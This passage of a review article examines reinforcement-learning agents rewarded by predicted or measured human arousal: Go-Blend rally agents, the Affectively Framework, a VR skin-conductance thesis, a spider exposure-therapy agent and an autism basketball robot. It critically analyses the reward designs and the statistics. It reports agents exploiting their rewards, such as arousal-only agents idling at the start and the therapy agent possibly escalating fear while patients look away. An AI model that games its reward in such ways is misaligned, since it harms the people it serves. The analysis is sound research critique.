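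After 500,000 rounds, the result is the best fixed sequence of actions found, rather than a policy. Replaying the sequence works only because the researchers made the game deterministic, so the same actions always have the same effects. Go-Explore has a second phase that trains a policy to cope with chance, but the Go-Blend experiments left it out. These experiments show what kind of driving a reward favours, but give little evidence of how well an agent could respond to a changed track.

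### A reward that random play can earn

In *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect*, Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) first tried the method on a simpler game, in which a character runs along two lanes, collects coins and avoids obstacles. The arousal reward was the average of 1 − |agent's arousal − target| over the run. The target at each moment was all players' average arousal rating at that time in the game.

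Their weight applies to the arousal reward, so it equals 1 − λ in the notation used here, and the table shows it converted to λ. Values in both columns go up to 1, and each agent's result is an average of five runs.

| Player | Game score | Arousal reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, λ = 1 (score only) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Agent, λ = 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Agent, λ = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agent, λ = 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
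| Agent, λ = 0 (arousal only) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Random actions | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Humans | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Random play earned almost as much arousal reward as human play, and reached that level early in the game. Barthet and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. They suggested that the simple game led every agent through similar situations, so the lookup returned similar values.

The formula also gives high scores to noise. If the target stays at 0.5 and the agent's arousal is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average distance from the target is 0.25. Noise therefore scores 0.75, exactly what the random agent got. The real target sloped upward, since most players' ratings rose during the game, but a moderate slope changes the result only slightly.

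The agent trained only on arousal also came closer to the target than the humans did. This doesn't make its arousal more human, because the target is an average over many people and individual players depart from it.

### Three rewards for imitating experts

For the rally game, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, used only the 27 best players. All of them finished two laps within 88.25 seconds and collected the full 16 points, one for each checkpoint. The target $t_i$ is these players' average arousal at moment $i$, and $h_i$ is the agent's arousal from the lookup. The similarity between them is

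$$S_i=(1-|h_i-t_i|)^2$$

and the basic imitation reward is the average of $S_i$ over the drive so far. If the target is 0.5 and the agent's arousal is 0.7, the similarity is 0.8² = 0.64. At 0.9 it is 0.6² = 0.36.

The researchers squared the similarity to punish poor matches more, but squaring also gives a higher reward for one large error than for two small ones with the same total. An agent that is off by 0.2 at two moments averages 0.64, while one that is exactly right once and off by 0.4 once averages (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Subtracting the squared distance, as in $1-(h_i-t_i)^2$, would reverse the order, with 0.96 for the first agent and 0.92 for the second.

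The uncertainty reward divides each similarity by $1+\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the five ratings in the lookup. A similarity of 0.64 is unchanged if the ratings all agree, but falls to 0.53 if their standard deviation is 0.2. Since ratings lie between 0 and 1, disagreement can reduce the reward by at most about a third.

The confidence reward is +1 if the agent's arousal lies within the 95% confidence interval around the experts' average, and −1 otherwise. If the interval extends 0.1 on either side of the average, being off by 0.09 earns +1, while being off by 0.11 or by 0.5 earns −1. Because the reward is −1 everywhere outside the interval, it doesn't indicate whether the agent's arousal should rise or fall.

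### How well the rewards worked

Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues ran each version three times. They measured imitation with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two traces are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It falls when one trace has the right shape but the wrong level. The last column shows the share of moments within the experts' interval, calculated from their average confidence reward.

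| Reward | Points out of 16 | Match with experts' arousal | Moments within the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Game score | 12.3 | 0.11 | 27% |
| High arousal | 3.0 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Imitation, basic | 11.0 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Imitation, uncertainty | 9.3 | 0.72 | 65% |
| Imitation, confidence | 8.0 | 0.61 | 77% |

Agents using any of the three imitation rewards reproduced the experts' arousal far better than the other agents did. This measure also separates imitation from random play, which the 2021 reward barely did. However, the search and the evaluation used the same target and recordings, so the results show only that Go-Blend can find a drive that fits the lookup. Showing that people driving that way feel the same would require a test with new players.

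The agent that sought high arousal illustrates the valence problem. It swerved off course for no visible reason, spent about 60% of its time off the road and did not finish the first lap. Barthet and colleagues suspect that the agent reproduced players' mistakes because frustration had led the players to rate those mistakes as highly arousing.

The basic imitation agent scored 11 points without any reward for scoring. Expert arousal may not be the only reason, because the lookup also contains information about how experts drive. Its features include speed and score, so to match an expert's arousal late in the race, an agent may have to get into a situation like the expert's.

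Results for other groups of players support the same conclusion. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans*, sorted the 108 sessions into four groups by how people played. Agents that imitated only players' arousal scored 4.3 points when they copied beginners, 2.7 when they copied intermediate players, 7.0 when they copied advanced players and 11.0 when they copied experts. The intermediate players themselves averaged 16 points, so copying the arousal of people who finish the race isn't enough to finish it. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues suggest that experts' shorter races pushed the search towards efficient driving.

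Averaging also gives the agent no bonus for continuing, whereas McDuff and Kapoor's car received more reward for every step it survived. Averaging can favour stopping early, because ten moments averaging 0.9 score higher than a hundred averaging 0.8. The agents that imitated beginners had this problem and settled on short drives that ended before the time limit.

### Choosing where to explore

In a second experiment, *Play with Emotion* rewarded the agent only for its score and used arousal to decide which saved state to explore next. The more closely the drive leading to a state matched the experts' arousal, the more likely the program was to pick that state. A state with an imitation reward of 0.8 was twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.4. Another version was also less likely to pick states it had already explored often.

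| Choice of saved state | Points out of 16 | Share of possible states reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12.33 ± 0.53 | 71.7% |
| By arousal match | 13.33 ± 0.53 | 73.0% |
| By arousal match and few visits | 12.67 ± 0.53 | 72.4% |

Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that arousal improves exploration and performance, and that this validates, in games, Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis that bodily states help guide decisions. The results are too weak to support these conclusions. The largest gain is one checkpoint, with three runs per version. Since scores are whole numbers, the published averages and margins fit runs of 12, 12 and 13 points for random choice and 13, 13 and 14 for choice by arousal match. A t-test on these six scores gives a p-value of about 0.10, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the method of choosing had no effect.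 The published margins are also too narrow for so few runs, since the usual small-sample formula gives about ±1.4.

More runs could show whether the gain is real, but the experiment still wouldn't test Damasio's hypothesis. His markers come from a person's own good and bad outcomes, whereas Go-Blend's arousal signal comes from other people and doesn't mark outcomes as good or bad. The signal also affects only where the search resumes, not which action the agent takes, because the actions are random.

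The researchers explain the gain without somatic markers. Players rated off-road and mid-air moments as more arousing, which probably made arousal there easier to predict. The search then resumed more often from those parts of the track and found better ways through them. Time off the road fell from 34% to 28% when the search chose states by arousal match. Choosing states by how closely their speed matches the experts' might help just as much, and comparing the two methods would show whether arousal itself contributes anything.

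### Agents that maximise arousal

The *Affectively Framework*, a 2024 software package by Barthet and colleagues, lets other researchers train agents on AGAIN's arousal ratings. It includes the rally game, a platform game called Pirates and a shooting game called Heist. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a standard method, and the arousal reward encourages increases in arousal instead of imitation.

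Every three seconds, the program compares the agent's last two three-second windows with the five most similar pairs of windows in the recordings. The reward is 1 if arousal rose in all five pairs, 0 if it fell in all five, and between 0 and 1 if it rose in some and fell in others. As in Go-Blend, the published weight applies to arousal, so a published weight of 0 is λ = 1 here, and a weight of 1 is λ = 0. The table gives the score as a share of the maximum, followed by the average arousal reward.

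| Player | Pirates | Heist | Rally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.50 |
| Random actions | 0.08 / 0.58 | 0.03 / 0.59 | 0.01 / 0.40 |
| Agent, λ = 1 (playing only) | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.42 |
| Agent, λ = 0.5 | 0.00 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.39 |
| Agent, λ = 0 (arousal only) | 0.00 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.59 |

The arousal-only agents are the ones described earlier that stayed near the start and scored nothing. The form of the reward helps to explain why staying there earned so much of it. Human ratings rose about as often as they fell, which corresponds to an average reward of 0.50. The agent in Pirates averaged 0.86, as if arousal kept rising through nearly all of the forty readings in a two-minute game. The model's input covers only the last six seconds, so its predictions can't reflect how many times the same scene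 has already repeated. There is also no penalty when arousal falls, much as there was none when Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle headed away from its goal.

In Pirates, giving half the weight to playing did not prevent this. The agent explored further into the level early in training, then returned to the start and stayed there. In the rally game, the same weight raised the score from 0.41 to 0.65, but the arousal reward fell slightly, so finding more exciting moments doesn't explain the better driving. The researchers trained only one agent for each setting and tested it thirty times. The improvement could therefore be luck in training, which repeated tests of the same agent can't reveal.

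### Designing tracks to produce arousal

An agent can also change the game instead of playing it. Barthet, Branco and colleagues used Go-Blend to build rally tracks from straights, bends, loops and bridges. A simple program drove each track while a lookup predicted whether arousal rose or fell. The closer this predicted trace came to a target trace, the higher the track-building agent's reward. The targets were steadily rising arousal, steadily falling arousal, and a rise followed by a fall and another rise.

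Tracks meant to raise arousal had an average of 5.1 loops and bridges, compared with 3.8 on tracks meant to lower it. For a group that the researchers call unexcited experts, the best tracks produced the intended rise at 97% of readings, but the intended fall at only 53%. For excited experts, the figures were 76% for a rise and 98% for a fall.

The design contributed less to the high figures than it might seem, because randomly built tracks already reached 90% for raising arousal in unexcited experts and 89% for lowering it in excited ones. Much of the result must come from the lookup and from the program's driving, which was more like a beginner's than an expert's. Predictions for new layouts are also uncertain because all the ratings came from a single track, and Barthet and colleagues did not test the tracks on people.

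### Adding bodily signals

More recent work suggests that game records alone miss some causes of arousal. In *PREFAB* (2026), a study of ways to collect arousal ratings with fewer resources, many players reported that the overall situation affected them more than single events did. Examples were being low on health when the only health pack was behind the enemies, or having little time left and many opponents. *PREFAB* suggests that bodily signals could be added, for instance from textile sensors in the game controller.

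*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) describes a robot that plays games with people. Its reward combines the game result with an emotion score that counts peaks in the user's skin conductance. The robot can make the game harder or easier, or leave it unchanged. Its state includes whether the user is winning, whether arousal is present and what emotion the user's face shows. The facial expression could help the robot distinguish an excited player from a frustrated one, which AGAIN's arousal ratings can't do.

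## Virtual reality that adapts to skin conductance

The driving and game-playing agents learned mostly from recordings researchers had made in advance. A virtual-reality system can instead measure the wearer's skin conductance and change the scene while they watch. Its agent has to learn from a signal that arrives late, and from a person who reacts less and less to things they have seen before.

*Algorithmic Induction of Physiological States* (Berkers, 2019) addresses both problems. The thesis extends a 2018 workshop paper with Jonathan Giron and Doron Friedman, and its long-term aim is a system that raises or lowers a person's arousal by choosing what to show them. Twenty-one people wearing headsets entered a large, gloomy virtual room. Spiders, snakes and a claustrophobic scene each appeared ten times in shuffled order, for 10 seconds with 10 seconds of rest in between. Most people responded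 strongly to one or two of the three and very weakly to at least one other, which is a reason to let an agent learn about each person separately.

### Linking a response to its cause

To turn each response into a reward, Berkers first subtracts a baseline $b$, the average skin conductance in the five seconds before the stimulus appears. The reward is then the peak between seconds 7 and 15 minus the mean of the first seven seconds:

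$$R=\max_{7\le t\le 15}\big[SC(t)-b\big]-\operatorname*{mean}_{0\le t\le 7}\big[SC(t)-b\big]$$

where $SC(t)$ is the conductance $t$ seconds after the stimulus appears. Since $b$ occurs in both terms, it cancels out, and the reward would be the same without it.

Skin conductance responds with a delay, so stimuli start 20 seconds apart, and the formula uses a measurement window that closes five seconds before the next stimulus. Most of the response in that window should therefore come from the stimulus the agent has just chosen. But this limits the agent to three actions a minute.

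Measuring the rise relative to the conductance level a few seconds earlier also removes most of the slow drift. If a warming hand raises conductance by 0.5 µS over ten minutes, the drift adds less than 0.01 µS to the reward for any one stimulus.

The fixed window favours people who respond slowly. Suppose one person's conductance stays at 5 µS for seven seconds and then peaks at 6, for a reward of 1. Another person's reaches 6 µS after four seconds and falls to 5.3 by the seventh. If this person's average over the first seven seconds is 5.6, the reward is −0.3, although the response was just as large. The window also continues for five seconds after the stimulus disappears, so a response to the disappearance can count towards the reward.

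### Habituation makes the reward fall

As a person habituates to a stimulus, the reward for showing it again falls. Berkers modelled this in a simulator that used data from one participant. Each stimulus has an initial reward, which falls by a fixed percentage every time the agent shows it. The last column, calculated from the published values, gives the reward for the eleventh showing.

| Stimulus | First reward | Loss per showing | Reward after ten showings |
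| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snakes | 9.0 | 2.9% | 6.7 |
| Claustrophobic scene | 7.2 | 8.6% | 2.9 |
| Spiders | 7.1 | 22.0% | 0.6 |

For 50 showings, the best selection is 36 of snakes, 10 of the claustrophobic scene and 4 of spiders. After that, one more showing of any of the three would earn between 2.6 and 3.1, so changing the mix would gain nothing.

An agent that gives all its past experience equal weight adapts too slowly to this decline. The agents in the simulator keep an estimate $Q$ of the reward for each stimulus and update it after each showing:

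$$Q\leftarrow Q+\beta\,(r-Q)$$

With $\beta=1/N$, where $N$ is the number of showings so far, $Q$ is the plain average of all the rewards. After ten more showings, an old reward still makes up 9% of the estimate. Berkers instead used a constant $\beta$ of 0.3, which reduces that share to less than 1%.

With this setting, two simple methods came close to the best possible total. One, ε-greedy, picks the stimulus with the highest estimate but makes a random choice 10% of the time. The other, adaptive pursuit, gradually shifts towards the stimulus that currently looks best but keeps the probability of choosing each one at about 10% or more. Because both methods keep trying other stimuli, the agent can detect when one of them has become the better choice. In a version of the simulator without habituation, adaptive pursuit did best with a minimum probability of 0.1%, because an agent has little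 reason to keep exploring when the rewards don't drift.

### Giving a response time to recover

A response that has faded can return if the person doesn't see the stimulus for a while. In the next version of the simulator, the response recovers fully if at least six steps have passed since the person last saw the stimulus. Always choosing the stimulus with the highest current reward can then be a very bad strategy.

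In an invented example, three stimuli each start with a reward of 10 and lose 20% with each showing. An agent that always picks the strongest will rotate through them, so each returns after three steps and never recovers. Over 50 steps, the agent collects about 146. If it instead shows the first stimulus three times in a row, then the second and then the third, each has recovered by its next turn. The rewards are then 10, 8 and 6.4 in every block of three, and the total is about 408.

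To learn this, the agent needs a record of what it has shown recently. Berkers used the last six stimuli as the state, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible states, and trained the agent with SARSA. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. It did worse than ε-greedy at first and overtook it after about 25 episodes of 50 steps. It also did better when Berkers gave the stimuli random starting rewards and rates of decline.

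Those 25 episodes contain 1,250 showings, which would take a live person almost seven hours at 20 seconds each. A longer recovery time would make learning even slower, because a memory of ten stimuli has 59,049 possible states.

All of this learning took place in the simulator, which used one participant's data. That participant's responses to the three stimuli did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so the apparent advantage of snakes may be due to chance. Berkers chose the six-step recovery time arbitrarily and stretched the decline over ten real showings to cover fifty simulated ones, so people may habituate faster than the simulator suggests. The habituation formulas also contain no random noise. The experiments therefore show which methods can handle habituation and recovery if people behave roughly like the formulas, but not whether an agent can control a live person's arousal.

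A live agent can learn more easily when its reward is immediate and clear. Berkers describes an experiment by Rovira and Slater (2017) in which an agent chose where spacecraft attacked in a virtual-reality game. The agent's reward depended on where the player stood, and it generally learned to guide players to a chosen spot without their knowing that this was its goal.

### A virtual spider and 100 virtual people

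The spider system introduced at the start, intended for exposure therapy, is the most complete live test of an arousal reward in virtual reality covered here. Its designers first tested it in simulation, without people, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2021) describes this simulation, in which an agent adjusts a spider to bring a virtual person's stress to a target level.

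The spider has six attributes. The table gives their values in the later study with people, which differ slightly from those in the simulation.

| Attribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion | Standing | Walking | Jumping |
| Amount of movement | Slight | Moderate | Too much |
| Closeness | Far away | In the middle | Very close |
| Size | Small | Medium | Large |
| Hair | None | Hairy | – |
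| Colour | Grey | Red | Black |

The virtual spider has five attributes with three values each and one with two, so the agent has 3⁵ × 2 = 486 states, one for each possible spider. An action raises or lowers one attribute by one step, much as a therapist would change the exposure gradually.

Each virtual person was a formula that added up the effects of the six attributes. The weights varied around averages from a survey of 194 people who feared spiders. For one virtual person, stress on a scale from 0 to 10 was

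$$1.37\,(0.97a_1+0.87a_2+0.07a_3+0.63a_4+0.67a_5+0.77a_6)$$

where $a_1$ to $a_6$ are the attributes in the order of the table. For this person, changing locomotion from 0 to 2 adds 2.7 points of stress, while bringing the spider from far away to very close adds only 0.2.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues compared Q-learning with random changes and two standard search methods. Greedy search tries all the neighbouring spiders and moves to the best one, and a genetic algorithm combines the attributes of good spiders. The table shows the average number of spiders each method presented before it found one that produced the target stress, starting from the mildest spider. The percentage of successful runs is in brackets. The averages include only successful runs, and the limit was 100 iterations.

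| Method | Target 1–3 | Target 4–6 | Target 7–9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random changes | 5.3 (99%) | 11.2 (100%) | 39.9 (82%) |
| Greedy search | 11.2 (100%) | 22.0 (99%) | 37.4 (63%) |
| Genetic algorithm | 9.9 (100%) | 25.3 (100%) | 49.1 (100%) |
| Q-learning, random starting values | 6.2 (99%) | 8.4 (100%) | 33.1 (90%) |
| Q-learning, starting values of zero | 4.0 (100%) | 11.4 (98%) | 29.0 (53%) |

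Q-learning usually needed the fewest spiders, but random changes did not need many more. High targets took about 30 spiders even with Q-learning, although six changes would be enough for the virtual person above, because raising locomotion, amount of movement and colour to 2 gives a stress of 7.2. The agent used most of its changes to find out which ones worked.

These virtual people never habituated, unlike the simulated participant in Berkers's thesis, so a spider that produced the target stress once would always produce it again. Adapting to real people is likely to be harder.

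### Live sessions with 22 people

Before testing the agent on people, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues checked whether virtual spiders could cause anxiety. Twenty-three people without arachnophobia spent seven minutes in a pleasant landscape and then seven in a morgue full of spiders, where eerie sounds played. They reported more distress in the morgue, and their heart rate variability changed, though the morgue itself may have contributed to both effects.

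In the main study, 22 people aged 18 to 35, 11 men and 11 women, viewed a single virtual spider. The team published the study at length in 2024 and more briefly in *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025). Each person completed two sessions, watching a relaxing scene for 120 seconds and then the spider for 280 seconds in each. The learning agent controlled the spider in one session and a rule-based program controlled it in the other, and half the participants had the learning agent first. An electrode on the left palm measured skin conductance, and participants continuously rated their distress from 0 to 100 on a scale inside the headset.

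The program converted skin conductance level (SCL) to an anxiety level from 0 to 10:

$$\text{level}=10\times\frac{SCL-SCL_{\min}}{20-SCL_{\min}}$$

where $SCL_{\min}$ is the person's lowest reading in the relaxing scene and 20 µS is an assumed maximum for everyone. The target was 3 for the first 140 seconds and 7 for the next 140. For someone with a minimum of 2 µS, these targets correspond to 7.4 and 14.6 µS.

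The reward was bell-shaped and peaked at 1 at the target. For targets of 3 and 7, the formula from the 2021 simulation gives the following values, which match an example in the 2024 paper to within rounding.

| Distance from target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.12 | −0.26 | −0.64 | −1 |

The reward curve is almost flat near the target, so the agent gains only 0.06 by correcting the last point of error. When the target switches from 3 to 7, the reward for a spider that produces level 3 drops from 1 to 0.12, and much of what the agent learned in the first half becomes misleading.

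Each session began with the mildest spider, with all attributes at 0, and the agent's first changes were random. The spider changed every 20 seconds. The team chose this interval after a pilot with three people, to give SCL time to respond without boring participants. Each session had time for about 14 changes, or seven for each target. In the simulation, Q-learning had needed about 30 spiders to reach a high target from the mildest one.

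Because this reward uses the skin conductance level (SCL) rather than its recent rise, which Berkers's used, it is more vulnerable to drift and to the effects of earlier spiders. If a jumping spider raises SCL for a minute, the agent also credits the next two changes with that higher level.

### How close each method came to the target

The rule-based program, which Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues adapted from work by Kritikos and colleagues, also read the person's skin conductance level. It compared the current level with the target, used fixed thresholds to determine which attributes could be changed, and picked one of those attributes at random.

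| Measure | Learning agent | Rule-based program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error in SCL, target 3 | 3.31 | 2.63 |
| Squared error in SCL, target 7 | 6.82 | 22.34 |
| Squared error in self-rated distress, target 30 | 367 | 273 |
| Squared error in self-rated distress, target 70 | 891 | 1,538 |
| Rise in SCL from first half to second | 2.28 | 0.94 |
| Rise in self-rated distress from first half to second | 21.8 | 15.0 |
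| Anxiety questionnaire, from 20 to 80 | 57.3 | 46.2 |

At the high target, the learning agent was significantly more accurate on both measures. Taking square roots of the errors gives the agent a typical error of 2.6 points for SCL and 30 for distress, compared with 4.7 and 39 for the other method. At the low target, the two methods did not differ significantly.

Neither method raised anxiety as much as intended. Skin conductance level was meant to rise by 4 points and distress by 40 between the two halves, but the learning agent raised each by a little over half the target amount.

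The SCL results are the weakest evidence that the agent controlled anxiety, because SCL also determined its reward. They show that the agent could influence SCL, whether or not SCL reflected anxiety. The number and size of brief skin conductance responses also rose significantly with the learning agent but not with the rules, though these were measured with the same electrode.

The self-ratings are a more independent measure than SCL because the agent never received them. The learning agent also did better on this measure, but by less. At the high distress target, its error was 42% lower than that of the rules on self-ratings and 69% lower on SCL. Distress also rose more between the two halves with the learning agent, but the difference between methods was not significant.

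People filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each session, and they scored 11 points higher after the learning agent's session than after the other one, so the agent's sessions were more frightening overall. The scores are a poor measure of its accuracy, since half of each session was supposed to be mild.

People most likely sweated more because they were afraid. Participants reported more tension, worry and disgust with the learning agent's spider, and 19 of the 22 found that session more stressful. But 17 also found it more exciting, so some of the arousal may have been a pleasant thrill, which the reward would also have counted as anxiety.

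### Do people fear different spiders?

An agent that learns about each person is useful only if people respond differently. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues took the spider that made each participant most anxious and sorted these spiders by their attributes into eight groups, each representing one to four people. Four people reacted most to spiders that were typically small and hairless, moved a lot and stayed at a middle distance. For another four, the typical spider was large, hairy and very close but moved only slightly.

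The researchers then compared people's reactions across the groups. Two participants, for example, reached an average maximum of 8 with spiders from their own group, 7 with those from one other group, and 2.5 to 5 with the rest. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues conclude that no single spider suits everyone.

This analysis is weak evidence that people fear different spider attributes, though that may well be true. The researchers assigned people to groups by their strongest reaction, so people were bound to react most to spiders from their own group. Each person also saw only about 30 of the 486 possible spiders, and not the same ones as other people. Even if everyone feared the same attributes, chance and the order of presentation would have given them different top spiders. Showing everyone the same set of spiders twice would be a better test, because a real personal difference should appear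 both times.

On one attribute, people largely agreed. Nineteen of the 22 were in groups whose typical spider jumped.

### Did the agent learn from the person?

The learning agent came closer to the high target, but this may have had little to do with learning. It stored a separate value for each possible change to each spider, 3,726 in all, and 14 changes can update at most 14 of them. Updating a value for one spider also doesn't affect the values for any other. If a person reacts strongly when a small grey spider starts to jump, the agent learns nothing about what would happen if a large black one did. Unless it starts with values from earlier participants, the agent can use what it has learned only when it returns to a spider it has shown before.

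Random changes could account for some of the pattern. A spider that starts with every attribute at 0 can only become more frightening at first, so random changes would tend to make the first half mild and the second half more frightening.

The rule-based program may also have been too limited for a fair comparison. It subtracts the target from the current level and divides by 10, so with a target of 7 the result can't be lower than −0.7. Under the published thresholds, the spider jumps or comes very close only if the result is below −0.7, and becomes large or black only if it is below −0.8. The program could therefore never have used the most frightening value for four of the six attributes, including the jumping that most people reacted to. For the virtual person in the formula above, a spider with every attribute at 1 gives a stress of only 5.5.

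The rule-based program may not have worked this way, because in an example the researchers adapted from their logs, it makes the spider jump with a target of 7. But if the published thresholds are right, the learning agent may have outperformed the rule-based program mainly because it could show more frightening spiders.

Two more control conditions would settle much of this. In one, the spider would change at random every 20 seconds. In the other, everyone would see the same sequence of mild spiders followed by frightening ones. If the learning agent came no closer to the target than these controls did, its advantage over the rules would not come from adapting to the person.

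### Preventing distress

An agent that deliberately causes anxiety can cause too much. In the Berkers experiment, participants could stop any stimulus by pressing a trigger. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues excluded people with arachnophobia because the team had no clinical training. Their agent changed only one attribute at a time, and the session stopped automatically if a participant reached maximum anxiety.

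Limiting each change to one attribute matters because the agent keeps exploring. It made a random choice 5% of the time. If each of the 14 changes carried that risk, about half of all sessions would have included at least one random choice after the early random phase. A single random choice can make a standing spider walk, but it can't turn a small, distant spider into a large one that jumps at the viewer.

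The automatic stop is less reliable if it depends on skin conductance. Suppose a person's conductance is 2 µS at rest and never rises above 10 µS, however frightened they are. The formula assumes a maximum of 20 µS for everyone, so their level could never exceed 4.4. With a target of 7, the agent would keep looking for a more frightening spider, and a stop set at level 10 would never trigger. The researchers could have estimated each person's maximum by startling them, but decided against it to avoid further distress. A second stop linked to the distress rating would protect people whose skin responds weakly.

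Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues point out that patients may also look away from the spider. If this lowers their skin conductance, the agent can earn more reward by making the spider more frightening while the patient is trying to avoid it. The team suggests eye tracking for future versions, which could help detect when patients look away.

Habituation was an obstacle to keeping arousal high in the Berkers simulator, but in exposure therapy it can be a sign of progress, because the aim is to make people less afraid. As a patient calms down, the same spider no longer raises arousal to the target, so the agent moves on to a more frightening one, much as a therapist would. But sweating can decline with repetition even if the patient would still avoid a real spider, so a falling signal does not prove that the treatment is working.

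Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues did not measure therapeutic outcomes, and they say the system is not ready for clinical use. They plan to design the next version with therapists and then run trials with patients. In *Automated Personalized Exposure Therapy Based on Physiological Measures*, Mahmoudi-Nejad (2021) had also planned a human study on fear of public speaking, but the 2024 and 2025 papers cover only fear of spiders.

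Virtual-reality therapy already works well without adapting, so a clinical trial would have to compare the agent with the non-adaptive version. In one early study the team cites, 83% of people treated with virtual spiders improved significantly, compared with none of those on a waiting list. It is still unknown whether keeping a patient's skin conductance near a chosen level would help more people recover or shorten their treatment.

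## Robots and room controls that adapt to the user's body

The spider agent treated a high skin conductance level as anxiety in every user. In the 2000s, a team at Vanderbilt University took a different approach with a robot that played basketball with autistic teenagers. They rewarded the robot according to the teenagers' liking, which a model trained on observers' reports predicted from several bodily signals.

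### The Vanderbilt basketball robot

Nilanjan Sarkar, a mechanical engineer, initially used bodily measurements to improve how people and robots work together. According to Vanderbilt University's *Robots monitor emotional state of children* (2009), he turned to autism after his nephew's diagnosis and began working with Wendy Stone, a professor of pediatrics. Changchun Liu and Karla Conn, who later published as Karla Conn Welch, worked on the studies as graduate students.

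Autistic children may not show their feelings in ways that other people can read. Welch, Lahiri and Sarkar (2011), in *Affect-Sensitive Computing and Autism*, give the example of a child who smiles while in mild pain. A program that reads faces would misjudge this child, but sensors on the chest and fingers give a reading regardless of facial expression.

In the first stage, six participants aged 13 to 16 solved anagrams in three sessions and played Pong, a table-tennis computer game, in three more. The researchers varied the difficulty, for instance by changing the speed of the ball, to produce different levels of liking, anxiety and engagement. Sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, skin conductance and muscle activity. After every short stretch of play, the child, a parent and an observing therapist each rated the three states as high or low (Welch, Warren and colleagues, 2009,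 *Adaptive Robotic Techniques in Children with Autism*).

The team trained a separate support vector machine for each participant. This method looks for the best boundary between two groups of examples, here the high and low ratings. *Affect Recognition in Robot Assisted Rehabilitation of Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Liu, Conn and colleagues, 2007) reports that the predictions matched the therapist's ratings about 83% of the time. *Psychophysiological Analysis of Affective States in Human-Computer Interaction for Children with Autism* (Welch, 2009) gives the figure as 82.9%. Heart and skin signals separated high from low ratings better than muscle signals did.

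The same six participants then threw balls at a hoop that a robotic arm moved back and forth or up and down. In one session the robot chose at random among three ways of playing, using each equally often, and in the other it chose by reinforcement learning. After each round, the child's model predicted from the bodily signals whether liking was high. This prediction was the robot's reward, so the robot gradually favoured the way of playing that seemed to please that child.

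*Online Affect Detection and Robot Behavior Adaptation for Intervention of Children* (Liu, Conn and colleagues, 2008) reports that the models predicted liking correctly 81.1% of the time during live play. In the random session, the therapist's ratings of liking differed significantly between the three ways of playing for five of the six participants, and moderately for the sixth. The participants did not all prefer the same way of playing, so the robot had individual preferences to learn. Welch and colleagues found that liking was higher in the learning session than in the random session, a difference significant at the 99.5% confidence level. Their 2009 conference abstract is more cautious, concluding only that the robot "could maintain and possibly increase" liking.

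The evidence better supports the cautious version. If liking rose in all six participants, a test that only counts how many improved would give a p-value of about 0.03, so the stronger figure depends on the size of the changes or on treating one child's repeated ratings as separate evidence. The random session also seems, from the numbering, to have come first, so practice alone could have made the second session more enjoyable.

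A robot that always played the way the child liked best in the random session would be a useful control, and it would need no sensors after the first day. If it pleased the children as much as the learning robot did, the live signals would have added nothing to what the therapist already knew.

### How prediction errors change the reward

An 81% accurate reward is good enough for learning if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose a child enjoys a way of playing in a share $q$ of the rounds, and the model is right with probability $c$ whether or not the child is enjoying the game. The share of rounds in which it predicts enjoyment is then

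$$cq+(1-c)(1-q)=(1-c)+(2c-1)\,q$$

With $c=0.811$, three ways of playing that the child enjoys in 80%, 60% and 40% of rounds earn average rewards of 0.69, 0.56 and 0.44. The order is correct, but the gaps are only 62% as large as the true ones, so the robot needs roughly two and a half times as many rounds to be equally sure which is best.

Errors are more serious when they are more common in one game than in another. For example, a hoop moving up and down might make the child jump, and the model might misread exertion as enjoyment in 40% of the rounds the child doesn't enjoy. If the child enjoys the jumping game half the time and a calmer game 60% of the time, the average reward would be 0.61 for the jumping game and 0.56 for the calmer one. The robot would settle on the game the child likes less, and more rounds would strengthen that preference.

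According to Vanderbilt University, the models trained on computer games were equally accurate in basketball. This is encouraging because basketball involves much more movement. But overall accuracy can stay the same even if errors become concentrated in one way of playing, so only separate figures for each way of playing would rule this out.

### The therapist's ratings as the standard

The models predict how a therapist would rate a child's emotional state. Stone explained that autistic children are not always good reporters of their own feelings, which is a reason to rely on an experienced observer. According to Vanderbilt University, a model is about as good as an experienced therapist at identifying a child's emotional state. But the team trained and tested the models on a therapist's ratings, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either was right. If the therapist mistakes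 quiet concentration for boredom, the model will learn the same mistake.

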